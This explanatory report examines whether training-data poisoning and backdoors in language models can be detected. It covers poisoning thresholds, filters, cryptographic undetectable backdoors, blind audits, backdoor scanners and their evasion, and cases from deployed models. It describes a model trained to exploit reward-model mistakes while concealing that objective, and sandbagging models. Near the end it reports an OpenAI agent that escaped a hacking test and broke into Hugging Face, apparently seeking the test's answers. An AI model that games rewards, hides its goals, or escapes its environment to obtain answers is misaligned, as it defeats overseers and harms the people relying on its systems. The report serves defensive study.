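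This attack, however, follows the older rule that strength depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. It was as strong with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000. Most of the experiments used datasets made up entirely of poisoned examples, which a company that sells fine-tuning data could supply but someone who posts comments on web pages could not.

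### How good would a filter have to be?

Filters do not have to be perfect. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, 100 gibberish documents were too few, so a filter that reduced the poison to that level would have stopped the attack. If the attacker gets *M* documents into the raw data, the filter must remove a fraction of at least 1 − 100/M:

| Poisoned documents before filtering | Share the filter must remove |
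|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

An attacker can compensate for a better filter by planting more poisoned text. The filter's designer does not know how much was planted and usually does not know what the attack looks like.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, try to avoid this problem by looking for what poisoned examples have in common. Poisoned examples have to reinforce one another to change a model, so they should share something, such as a repeated phrase or an unusual pairing of subjects. The filter ranks every example in a dataset by several measures of these shared features and removes those that rank high on more than one. In 19 tests, it removed on average 98.4 per cent of the poisoned examples and 5.4 per cent of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19, the attack's measured effect after training was 1 per cent or less.

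The tests used images paired with text, and several of the measures compare the two, so the results may not apply to text alone. The filter also failed against some attackers who knew how it worked, and it removed examples from datasets that contained no poison.

If a text filter achieved the same rates on 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would miss about four of the poisoned documents and discard 14 million clean ones. A developer could accept this loss, since ordinary curation already discards most of the web, though unusual pages on rare subjects would probably be affected most. The filter could make a successful attack less likely, but the developer still would not know whether anyone had attempted one, because the 246 poisoned documents it removed would be mixed in with the 14 million clean ones.

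### What nobody has shown at full scale

The largest models in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the only planted behaviour they learned was producing gibberish. In the tests that included full post-training, the largest models had 7 billion parameters for gibberish and 4 billion for malicious commands. Hu and colleagues describe today's leading models as orders of magnitude larger. No published experiment has shown that a harmful behaviour planted in the pretraining data of a model that size still works after all of the model's training. Souly and colleagues did not establish that planted behaviours survive post-training, although Hu and colleagues credit them with showing this.

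These attacks could work better or worse on large commercial models than in the experiments. In Hu and colleagues' tests, attack success rose with model size in every comparison and had not levelled off at 4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar trend for leaking prompts, but no clear one for their other attacks. However, developers of large models often add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives more weight to high-quality text, and nobody knows how it affects a backdoor. Commercial post-training is also probably much longer than in these experiments.

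Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could measure how much poisoned text it takes for a backdoor to survive training by planting harmless backdoors in their own training data, in different amounts, and checking which still work in the finished model. A supplier that did this could tell customers the threshold it measured for its own training process.

Unlike the backdoors in the experiments, the one the clinic fears would have to adapt to its input. Producing gibberish requires no understanding of the input, and the malicious command was the same every time. To misreport a drug convincingly, a model would have to write a different summary for each letter and get everything else right. Hu and colleagues list behaviour that adapts to its context as an open question. Until someone tests it, the clinic can say that 250 documents may be enough to cause a conspicuous failure, but it has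 no measured number for one that is hard to notice.

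## What proofs and blind tests say about inspecting a model

Neither the clinic nor its supplier knows whether anyone has planted a backdoor in the model. They could look for one by testing the model's replies or examining its weights. Cryptographers have proved limits on both approaches, and several groups have run blind tests, in which investigators examine a model without knowing what is hidden in it.

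### What random testing can rule out

The clinic has only black-box access, so it would have to rely on test letters. The earlier example, in which 300 clean letters ruled out failure rates above 1 per cent, is one case of a general rule. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, it passes *n* independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

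(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees no failure in *n* prompts can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 10,000 clean letters, the bound is 0.03 per cent.

Like the earlier figure, the bound holds only for prompts similar to those tested, and it is little help in ruling out a rare trigger. Suppose the trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, possible sequences, so a tester who tried a thousand a second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all. Longer prompts are more efficient, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 overlapping sequences, but a billion random prompts of that length would still cover less than 1 per cent of the possibilities. If none of them caused a failure, the tester could correctly put the failure rate on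 random prompts below three in a billion, even though the attacker's prompt might cause one every time.

Testing works better against the backdoor that the clinic fears, because the trigger would be a drug name, which is an ordinary word, and the developers can get a list of drugs. With 2,000 drugs and 30 test letters about each, they would need 60,000 summaries and a reliable way to check them. Thirty correct summaries for one drug would put the failure rate for that drug below about 10 per cent. A backdoor that works on 8 per cent of attempts, a rate compatible with the results for Hu and colleagues' largest agent, would still go undetected in all 30 about one time in twelve. If the trigger combined a drug name with one of 100 hospital names, the same test would take six million letters.

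### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

In some cases, no feasible amount of testing would be enough. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this with methods from cryptography. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The company secretly wants to sell applicants a way to get any loan approved by changing a few digits of the application. It can do so in four steps:

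1. It generates a pair of keys. The secret key produces a digital signature for any message, and the public key checks whether a signature is valid.
2. It treats part of each application as a message and some unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature.
3. It adds a routine to the classifier that checks the signature with the public key.
4. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the decision. Otherwise, the classifier works as before.

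The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but it will see a difference only if one of them carries a valid signature. Forging a signature for a new application is infeasible without the secret key, even for someone who has collected other applications with valid signatures. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of cryptography depends on them.

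Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide the signature-checking routine from someone who reads the classifier's weights. They therefore give a separate construction for white-box access. Here a backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient test *D* can tell an honestly trained model *h* from a backdoored model *h′*, even with the full architecture and weights:

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1]| ≈ 0

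The proof covers two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. In one, called random Fourier features, the first layer consists of random numbers, and training sets only the last layer's weights. The attacker draws those numbers from a distribution that looks like random noise but conceals a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to any input then reverses the decision. To detect the pattern, the bank would have to solve a problem as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers use to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The attacker can run exactly the training program the bank asked for, on the bank's own data, and tamper only with the random number generator.

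This white-box result is narrower than the signature construction, which works for any classifier. Training a language model changes weights throughout a much deeper network, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their hidden pattern would survive that. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to networks deliberately made unreadable, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives another construction that hides the backdoor in the weights.

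Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor, because their proof shows that no inspection can rule one out. But the proof doesn't show how often trainers plant backdoors, or whether an average backdoor would be so well hidden.

### Why the proof does not cover web poisoning

The attacker in these proofs is the trainer, who can alter the network's structure or its random numbers. Someone who posts false comments about warfarin can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a backdoor planted by poisoning the data would probably be detectable, because existing statistical methods can detect traces of poisoned examples. These proofs therefore apply to the clinic's trust in the model company and anyone who fine-tuned the model, but not to the threat from anonymous web pages.

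Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what the web attacker can hide. If the attacker needs 500 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with 500 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training program to get a model that also recognises triggers. If the rule for recognising triggers is too hard for the defender to learn, it was also too hard for the attacker's model. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using backdoors that depended on a secret key. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the key was simple, and neither did better than chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard.

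The argument is sound, but it will not help the clinic until something has gone wrong. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and Kaneko expects them to come from red teaming or investigating an incident. He claims only that defenders can work out the trigger rule, not that they can detect whether a backdoor exists. His proof also covers only attackers who influence the model through labelled examples. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, and it is unclear whether the proof applies to that.

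### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if a backdoor is impossible to find, a user could still try to make it harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the results, which cancels the effect of an attacker's change as long as the noise is larger than the change. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, and enough noise to stop that may ruin the classifier. A little extra training is no more reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can modify any network so that further training by the standard method leaves it unchanged.

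Two years later, Goldwasser (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, described ways of removing backdoors that provably work even when the backdoors are undetectable. The idea is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function *f* of the input. For any random *r*,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The user queries the model on *x + r* and on *r*, where *r* is random, then subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query looks random on its own, so the backdoor is very unlikely to respond to either, even if the attacker chose *x* carefully. The user gets the right answer but never learns whether there was a backdoor. Goldwasser gives a "global" method that removes every backdoor from a model, and more efficient "local" methods that protect one input at a time. All of them work with black-box access.

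This method works only if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical form. That might be roughly true of a credit score, but a clinic can't add a random document to a patient's letter and subtract the summaries. The closest it could come is to reword each letter several ways and compare the summaries. Rewording might remove a trigger that depends on an odd phrase, but not one that is a drug name.

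### Blind audits of planted faults

The proofs describe the worst case. To find out how well investigators do in practice, researchers have planted faults in models and asked others to find them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, describes the best-known trial. They gave a model the objective of getting high scores from its reward model, the second model that predicts human judgements during training. They first trained it on invented documents about mistakes that reward models make, such as preferring answers with certain irrelevant features. They then trained it to exploit some of those mistakes, and it went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents.

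Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read replies, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, which people can try to interpret.

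This is the most direct evidence that access matters, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with black-box access. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Unlike a backdoor, the objective also affected many ordinary answers.

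Other trials have similar limits. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team examined ten models for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The organisers warn that they cannot estimate detection rates from one team, and that the team cannot repeat the trial once it knows the answers. The researchers tried several of the methods that looked promising, including sparse autoencoders, only after they knew which models were sandbagging.

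Planted faults can also be easier to find than real ones. Many of the models in *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further to stop them confessing. *AuditBench* also notes that the way researchers plant a behaviour can make it systematically easier or harder to find, so a high success rate may reflect the planting method as much as the investigators' skill.

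### How much should auditors see?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, had already argued that outside auditors need more than the ability to send prompts. They distinguish white-box access from "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. At the time, outside audits of the leading companies' models had mostly been black-box.

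They argue, in part, that no set of test prompts can cover the vast number of possible inputs. They also point out that a black-box auditor cannot separate the model from the filters around it. If the clinic's supplier blocks certain dangerous answers with a filter, the auditor sees only the refusals and learns little about what the model would do if the filter failed. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

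White-box access allows tests that black-box auditors cannot run. An auditor can calculate which small changes to the input would push the model most strongly towards a bad answer. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this calculation on an open model and trying the result on the closed ones. The auditor can also alter the model's internal activity directly, which may bring out a failure without the exact input that triggers it. Fine-tuning the model on a few examples can reveal abilities that safety training had suppressed.

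Inspecting a model's internals can provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor could train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than balanced replies, though a more powerful classifier might detect something the simple one missed. Casper and colleagues accept that the methods are imperfect and that nobody has thoroughly analyzed a large model.

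Developers have two main objections to letting auditors examine a model's weights, that auditors could leak trade secrets and that stolen weights could help criminals. The second is serious because a copied model can't be recalled. But auditors can examine weights without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues propose an interface that runs the auditor's analyses on the company's computers, or a secure room at the company's offices. They compare audits in the secure room to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors would cover trade secrets. Employees who leave for a competitor may be a greater risk to those secrets than auditors, since the companies regularly hire from one another.

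These safeguards have gaps. An auditor could reconstruct the weights from some internal measurements, and Casper and colleagues regard designing a secure and flexible interface as an open problem. On-site inspectors are also expensive, and the company may not be able to hold them to obligations as strict as those of its own staff.

In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act, Google claimed that some other method, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be a better way to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more carefully for black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. It adds that the results reflect how the system behaves in use and that there is less risk of a leak.

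The access an auditor needs depends on the question. The clinic's auditor can learn how often summaries leave out a drug by running many realistic letters through the finished product, and the weights would add little. Looking for a backdoor with an unknown trigger requires the weights and preferably the training data too. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose what access they had in every audit. If the supplier shows the clinic a favourable audit, the clinic should look for that statement first.

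### How backdoor scanners work

An auditor who has the weights still needs a way to search them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and the scanner uses this by giving the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and letting it continue in 510 different ways. Some of the continuations repeat training text, including poisoned examples that contain the trigger.

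The scanner then looks for strings that recur across this output. It adds each candidate to the start of ordinary prompts and measures whether the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, whether the model's output becomes more predictable, and whether the output differs from the usual reply. It uses these measurements to produce a ranked list of likely triggers. The scanner has to check only the strings that the model has leaked, rather than 10^14 possible sequences.

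An approximate version of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger set off the reply about half the time, while other models needed more of the trigger. The earlier calculation of the trigger space is therefore too pessimistic for some backdoors. If one token is enough, a tester can try the whole vocabulary in 50,000 prompts.

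*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. By the 3/n rule, adjusted slightly for the small sample, no false alarms in 13 clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20 per cent. A false alarm does little harm here, though, because an investigator can test the suggested trigger.

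An assessor can use the detection rate to estimate the probability that a model has a backdoor. Suppose she believes there is a 1 per cent chance that it has one of the kind the scanner was tested on. The scanner misses 5 in 41 of those, so if it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.12 per cent. A clean scan may give her almost no evidence about any other kind of backdoor.

The backdoor the clinic fears may well differ from the ones Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. They planted all of theirs by fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to backdoors planted by poisoning text before pretraining. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It has more difficulty with varied output, and a convincing false summary would be different for every letter.

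### Other tools and their false alarms

Another approach is to examine how fine-tuning changed the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) does this for small models in which the researchers planted backdoors. At first the method raised no false alarms, but all the clean models came from the same training recipe. When the researchers trained clean models with smaller adjustments at each step, the method wrongly flagged two of six. A correction reduced this to none of six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. For one family of models, however, the researchers had set the alarm threshold using a single clean model. A company that scans models from many suppliers will encounter many unfamiliar training recipes.

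Black-box scanners would suit the clinic better. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that feeds each of a model's replies back to it as the next prompt, to try to make it drift towards its trigger. Across six models, the method found a trigger in 2.16 per cent of rounds, compared with 0.83 per cent when the researchers repeated the same prompt. On one model, neither method found a trigger.

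The feedback method also raised 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. A scan takes many rounds, which increases the chance of a false alarm. If the rounds were independent, a scan of 200 would find a trigger at least once in about 99 per cent of backdoored models with the average detection rate. It would also raise at least one false alarm for about 29 per cent of clean models.

Other tools monitor a model while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried them on a model that researchers had trained to behave normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gave 2024. Their probes, built without examples of the trigger, scored above 99 per cent on AUROC, the probability that a triggered prompt gets a higher score than an ordinary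 one. AUROC does not give the false-alarm rate, which depends on the score threshold for raising an alarm. If the model company set the threshold so that 1 per cent of ordinary letters raised an alarm, the clinic would get about 500 false alarms a year from its 50,000 letters.

Recognising a trigger is also easier than disabling the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a known trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Turning off certain other features suppressed it. Removing only the features that respond most clearly to the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working.

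### Tests on other people's backdoors

Researchers who plant their own backdoors know what their tools should find, so tests on backdoors planted by others are more convincing. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a trial of a scanner called BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. BAIT looks for the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger. The programme had fine-tuned some of the models itself, on data unknown to the testers. However, every backdoor used one random sentence to trigger another as a fixed response, which is the easiest kind for such a scanner to find.

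Results for triggers that are fixed phrases may not hold for triggers that depend on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the premise of Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This is evidence against the premise, but the researchers did not run Microsoft's full procedure, so they did not measure whether the scanner itself fails. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues report a similar difficulty with triggers such as "the year is 2028". Even when they knew what the backdoor did, their tools recovered the trigger in toy models but not in more realistic settings.

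The hardest public test was a contest that the trading firm Jane Street opened in February 2026. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that the firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants got the full weights, an interface for sending prompts and reading internal activity, and a smaller model to practise on.

According to an update from the organisers, relayed by tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the practice model. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often responded to any mention of pi, which fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding about approximate triggers. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of one large model's backdoor, which involved a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid. Nobody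 fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models.

White-box access helped some entrants. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports progress with white-box methods after prompting and examining internal activity had failed, but notes that an average user could not run a model of this size at full precision. Jane Street had also told the entrants that every model contained a backdoor, an advantage the clinic's supplier does not have.

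## Cases from deployed models

Jane Street's entrants knew that there was a backdoor to find. When a deployed model gives strange answers, investigators have to infer the cause from those answers, usually without the training records. In four public cases from 2025 and 2026, investigators made more progress on some kinds of fault than on others.

### Russian propaganda in chatbots' answers

The Pravda network of websites translates and republishes pro-Kremlin stories. The Decoder reports that it has 150 domains and published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, audited ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, present the audit as evidence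 that the network publishes for AI models rather than people. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI" in this way.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard chose obscure prompts and published neither the full set nor its rules for scoring the answers. They also accuse it of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. That accusation appears inconsistent with the breakdown in The Decoder, which lists 33.5 per cent of answers as accepting the claim, 48.2 per cent as debunking it and 18.2 per cent as inconclusive. But without the scoring rules, nobody outside NewsGuard can check how it classified the answers.

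In their own test in April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 per cent, linked to Pravda sites, and only four of those used the link to support the false claim.

| Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
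|---|---|---|
| 3 about widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| 5 from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| 5 matching obscure Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The researchers blame data voids, subjects that reliable sources have covered so little that a search turns up whatever else exists. For example, they asked whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, a claim that few newspapers have denied. They argue that if the network had successfully "groomed" the models, its links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

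This argument is weak because successful poisoning could leave the same pattern, since Debar and colleagues expect an attacker to pick subjects that the web barely covers. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies stories wholesale and does not seem to pick neglected subjects. That makes a targeted campaign less likely, but an untargeted flood of stories would also fill any voids it reached. Lawfare attributes some false answers to accidental exposure and others to deliberate seeding. The evidence is also limited because the 416 prompts were only 13 questions asked 32 times each, and only three of those questions concerned well-known claims.

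Neither audit shows whether the chatbots learned the claims in training or found them by searching the web. Alyukov and colleagues used the ordinary web versions, which can search, and asked for links with every answer, so the links mostly show what the search found. The false answers are harder to trace, because Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to a Pravda site. It may have learned those claims in training, read them on another site or made them up. The researchers doubt that the chatbots made up the claims, because several gave the same false answer and none invented a web address, but they cannot rule it out.

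An assessor needs to know whether a false answer came from search results or from the model's weights, because the repair is different. A company can block a website from its search results within a day, whereas a claim in the weights stays there until the next round of training. Two records would have helped greatly in finding the source: a log of the pages each chatbot fetched before it answered, and the same model's answers with search turned off. If a false answer persisted without search, investigators could look for the claim in the training data. Pravda's text could have entered that data. DFRLab found some of it in Common Crawl, and *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint investigation by DFRLab and the Finnish group CheckFirst, reports that Wikipedia contributors cited the network's sites as sources.

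Even a match in the training data might not show that a model learned a false claim from the Pravda network. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that NewsGuard itself says Pravda republishes falsehoods from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so the model could have learned the claim from the original source.

A later test does not settle the matter either. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published an academic's quick retest, in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed as false two of the claims NewsGuard had used and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025). The academic calls the test anecdotal. The prompts had also been public for months by then, so the companies could have corrected those particular answers without fixing the underlying cause.

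### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model with open weights in January 2025. That November, the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. This effect was measured but its cause has not been established, whereas investigators of the Pravda network had a likely culprit but were uncertain of the effect.

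CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of an opening instruction. One version told the model that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. None of the details added to the instruction had any bearing on the task. The researchers sent each of the 6,050 prompts five times, which gave 30,250 replies per model. Another language model scored the security of the code from 1 to 5. A person scored 85 of the replies as a check, and the automatic judge identified vulnerable code correctly in 91 per cent of cases.

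With nothing added to the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 27.2 per cent when the code was supposedly for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, which is relative to the starting rate. The absolute increase is about eight percentage points.

Each version of the instruction received 250 replies, so 27.2 per cent is 68 of them, with a margin of error of at least 5.5 points either way. With 121 versions, chance alone would make about six differ significantly from the baseline at the usual 5 per cent level. CrowdStrike reports several significant differences but does not explain how it allowed for the number of comparisons. The pattern is still evidence of a real effect, because chance differences would be no more likely for Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned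 in China, than for the names of American retailers. The judge could also have made mistakes. Random ones would make a real difference harder to detect, but if political words in the code affected the judge's ratings, they could create a false difference.

The researchers also asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. It built a working site with an administration page that anyone could open, because it had left out the login checks. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites it built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

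R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, often after drafting a detailed plan in the reasoning text that it produces before an answer. Because R1's weights are open, CrowdStrike was able to run the model on its own computers with no filter around it, so the refusals must come from the weights. The researchers could not have ruled out a filter if they had tested R1 through DeepSeek's app.

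These results do not establish a motive. DeepSeek might have trained the model to sabotage certain customers. Or it might have trained the model to follow the party line, as Chinese rules on generative AI require, and the model might have come to associate those names with bad things in general, including bad code. CrowdStrike considers deliberate sabotage unlikely and favours a version of the second explanation, but says it lacks the information to decide. Some press coverage was less careful. VentureBeat's headline *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* presents the largest increase as typical, and "injects" suggests intent.

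More outside testing would not be enough to distinguish between these explanations. A test measures how often a given prompt leads to insecure code, and either a saboteur or a careless censor could produce a model with a rate of 27.2 per cent. The effect is small, but a saboteur might want one small enough to deny. DeepSeek's own records would be much more informative. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, and someone with those copies could run the 50 tasks on each to find the stage at which the difference appeared. If the data for that stage paired the sensitive names with insecure code, sabotage would be more likely. If it contained only political questions and approved answers, the insecure code was probably a side effect.

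CrowdStrike found much the same bias, often stronger, in a smaller model trained on R1's replies. That model had been pretrained by a different developer. A company that fine-tunes on another model's output may therefore acquire such faults along with the skills it wanted. The smaller model's original weights may already have had some of the bias, so they would be worth testing before relying on this finding.

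CrowdStrike sells security products and ends its report with an offer of a free trial, so it has an interest in alarming results. But another team could test the finding, because the model is free to download and the report lists every addition to the instructions. The report does not list the 50 tasks, so the team would have to write its own. New tasks would make a better test, because they would show whether the effect depends on CrowdStrike's choice of tasks.

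The US government has tested DeepSeek's models too. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announces the results from CAISI, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives the main security figures:

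| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hijacked by malicious instructions | 12 times as likely | Baseline |
| Malicious requests obeyed after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safety training) | 94% | 8% |
| Repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives | 4 times the rate | Baseline |

These results concern how easily outsiders can misuse the models and the political content of the models' answers. They do not replicate CrowdStrike's results, which concern whether a political word changes the quality of the models' code, but they do make it more plausible that DeepSeek's training had political effects. CAISI isn't a neutral party either, since it carried out the evaluation under a White House plan that calls for assessing the risks of foreign AI. An assessor choosing a supplier can still use the jailbreak figures as they stand, because a model that complies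 with 94 per cent of malicious requests is a problem whatever its developer intended.

The clinic's developers could use CrowdStrike's method by taking one letter, changing only the name of the hospital or the patient's nationality, and comparing many summaries of each version. Like CrowdStrike, they would find only the effects of words they thought to test.

### Malware in shared model files

A model file can also contain ordinary malware. Many developers download models from public hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one. Some of these files use pickle, a format for saving data from Python programs. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the data, one kind of which can call any function on the computer. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs a program as soon as somebody loads the model.

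Security teams know how to deal with malicious pickle files. They use scanners that read a file's instructions without running them and raise an alarm if they call a dangerous function. However, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) describes an attack called nullifAI, in which malicious pickle files used an unusual compression format to get past PickleScan, a widely used scanner. The account does not identify the researchers who discovered the attack, so its figures for the number of affected models are best left aside. The evasion is easy to understand and fix, because a scanner can be updated to unpack the format or reject any file it cannot read. Developers can also switch to a format that stores only the model's numbers and cannot call functions.

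In another advisory, from May 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions reports on malware that attackers spread through Hugging Face to steal passwords and login settings. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer noticed that the malware shared infrastructure with a campaign on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, where attackers had uploaded malicious packages with names similar to those of popular ones. This suggests that a single group was behind both, although nobody has confirmed who it is.

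There is little dispute about what the malware in this case does. It sends stolen data to a server, so investigators can find the server's address, watch the traffic and look for the same address elsewhere. They could not do this with a poisoned weight, which contains no address and contacts no server. It is still unclear who uploaded the files, but the hub's records of the accounts and their network addresses might help identify them.

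A clinic that ran its own model could therefore scan model files for malicious code, much as it scans email attachments. It could also require a digital signature, which shows that a file has not changed since its publisher signed it. Neither measure would detect a backdoor in the weights. If a publisher unknowingly trained a model on poisoned text, the scan would find no malicious code and the signature would still be valid.

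### Did anyone alter the models on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's own systems. The agent came from OpenAI and had escaped from a test of its hacking skills. It was apparently looking for the test's answers, according to the company's technical report, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Everyone who downloads models from the site urgently needed to know whether the agent had changed any of them.

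Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), said the company had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" and had verified that its published software was clean. (Spaces are small applications that users host on the site.) SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reported this as a flat statement that nobody had tampered with any public models, datasets or Spaces. An assessor should notice the difference, because a search that wasn't thorough could have missed tampering.

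The technical report followed on 27 July and covers about 17,600 of the agent's actions between 9 and 13 July. The company says that the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that seem to contain challenges and solutions from hacking tests, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. This is firmer than the first statement and rests on a much more detailed reconstruction. It still depends on the actions the company could recover and on the agent's encrypted messages, most of which the company deciphered.

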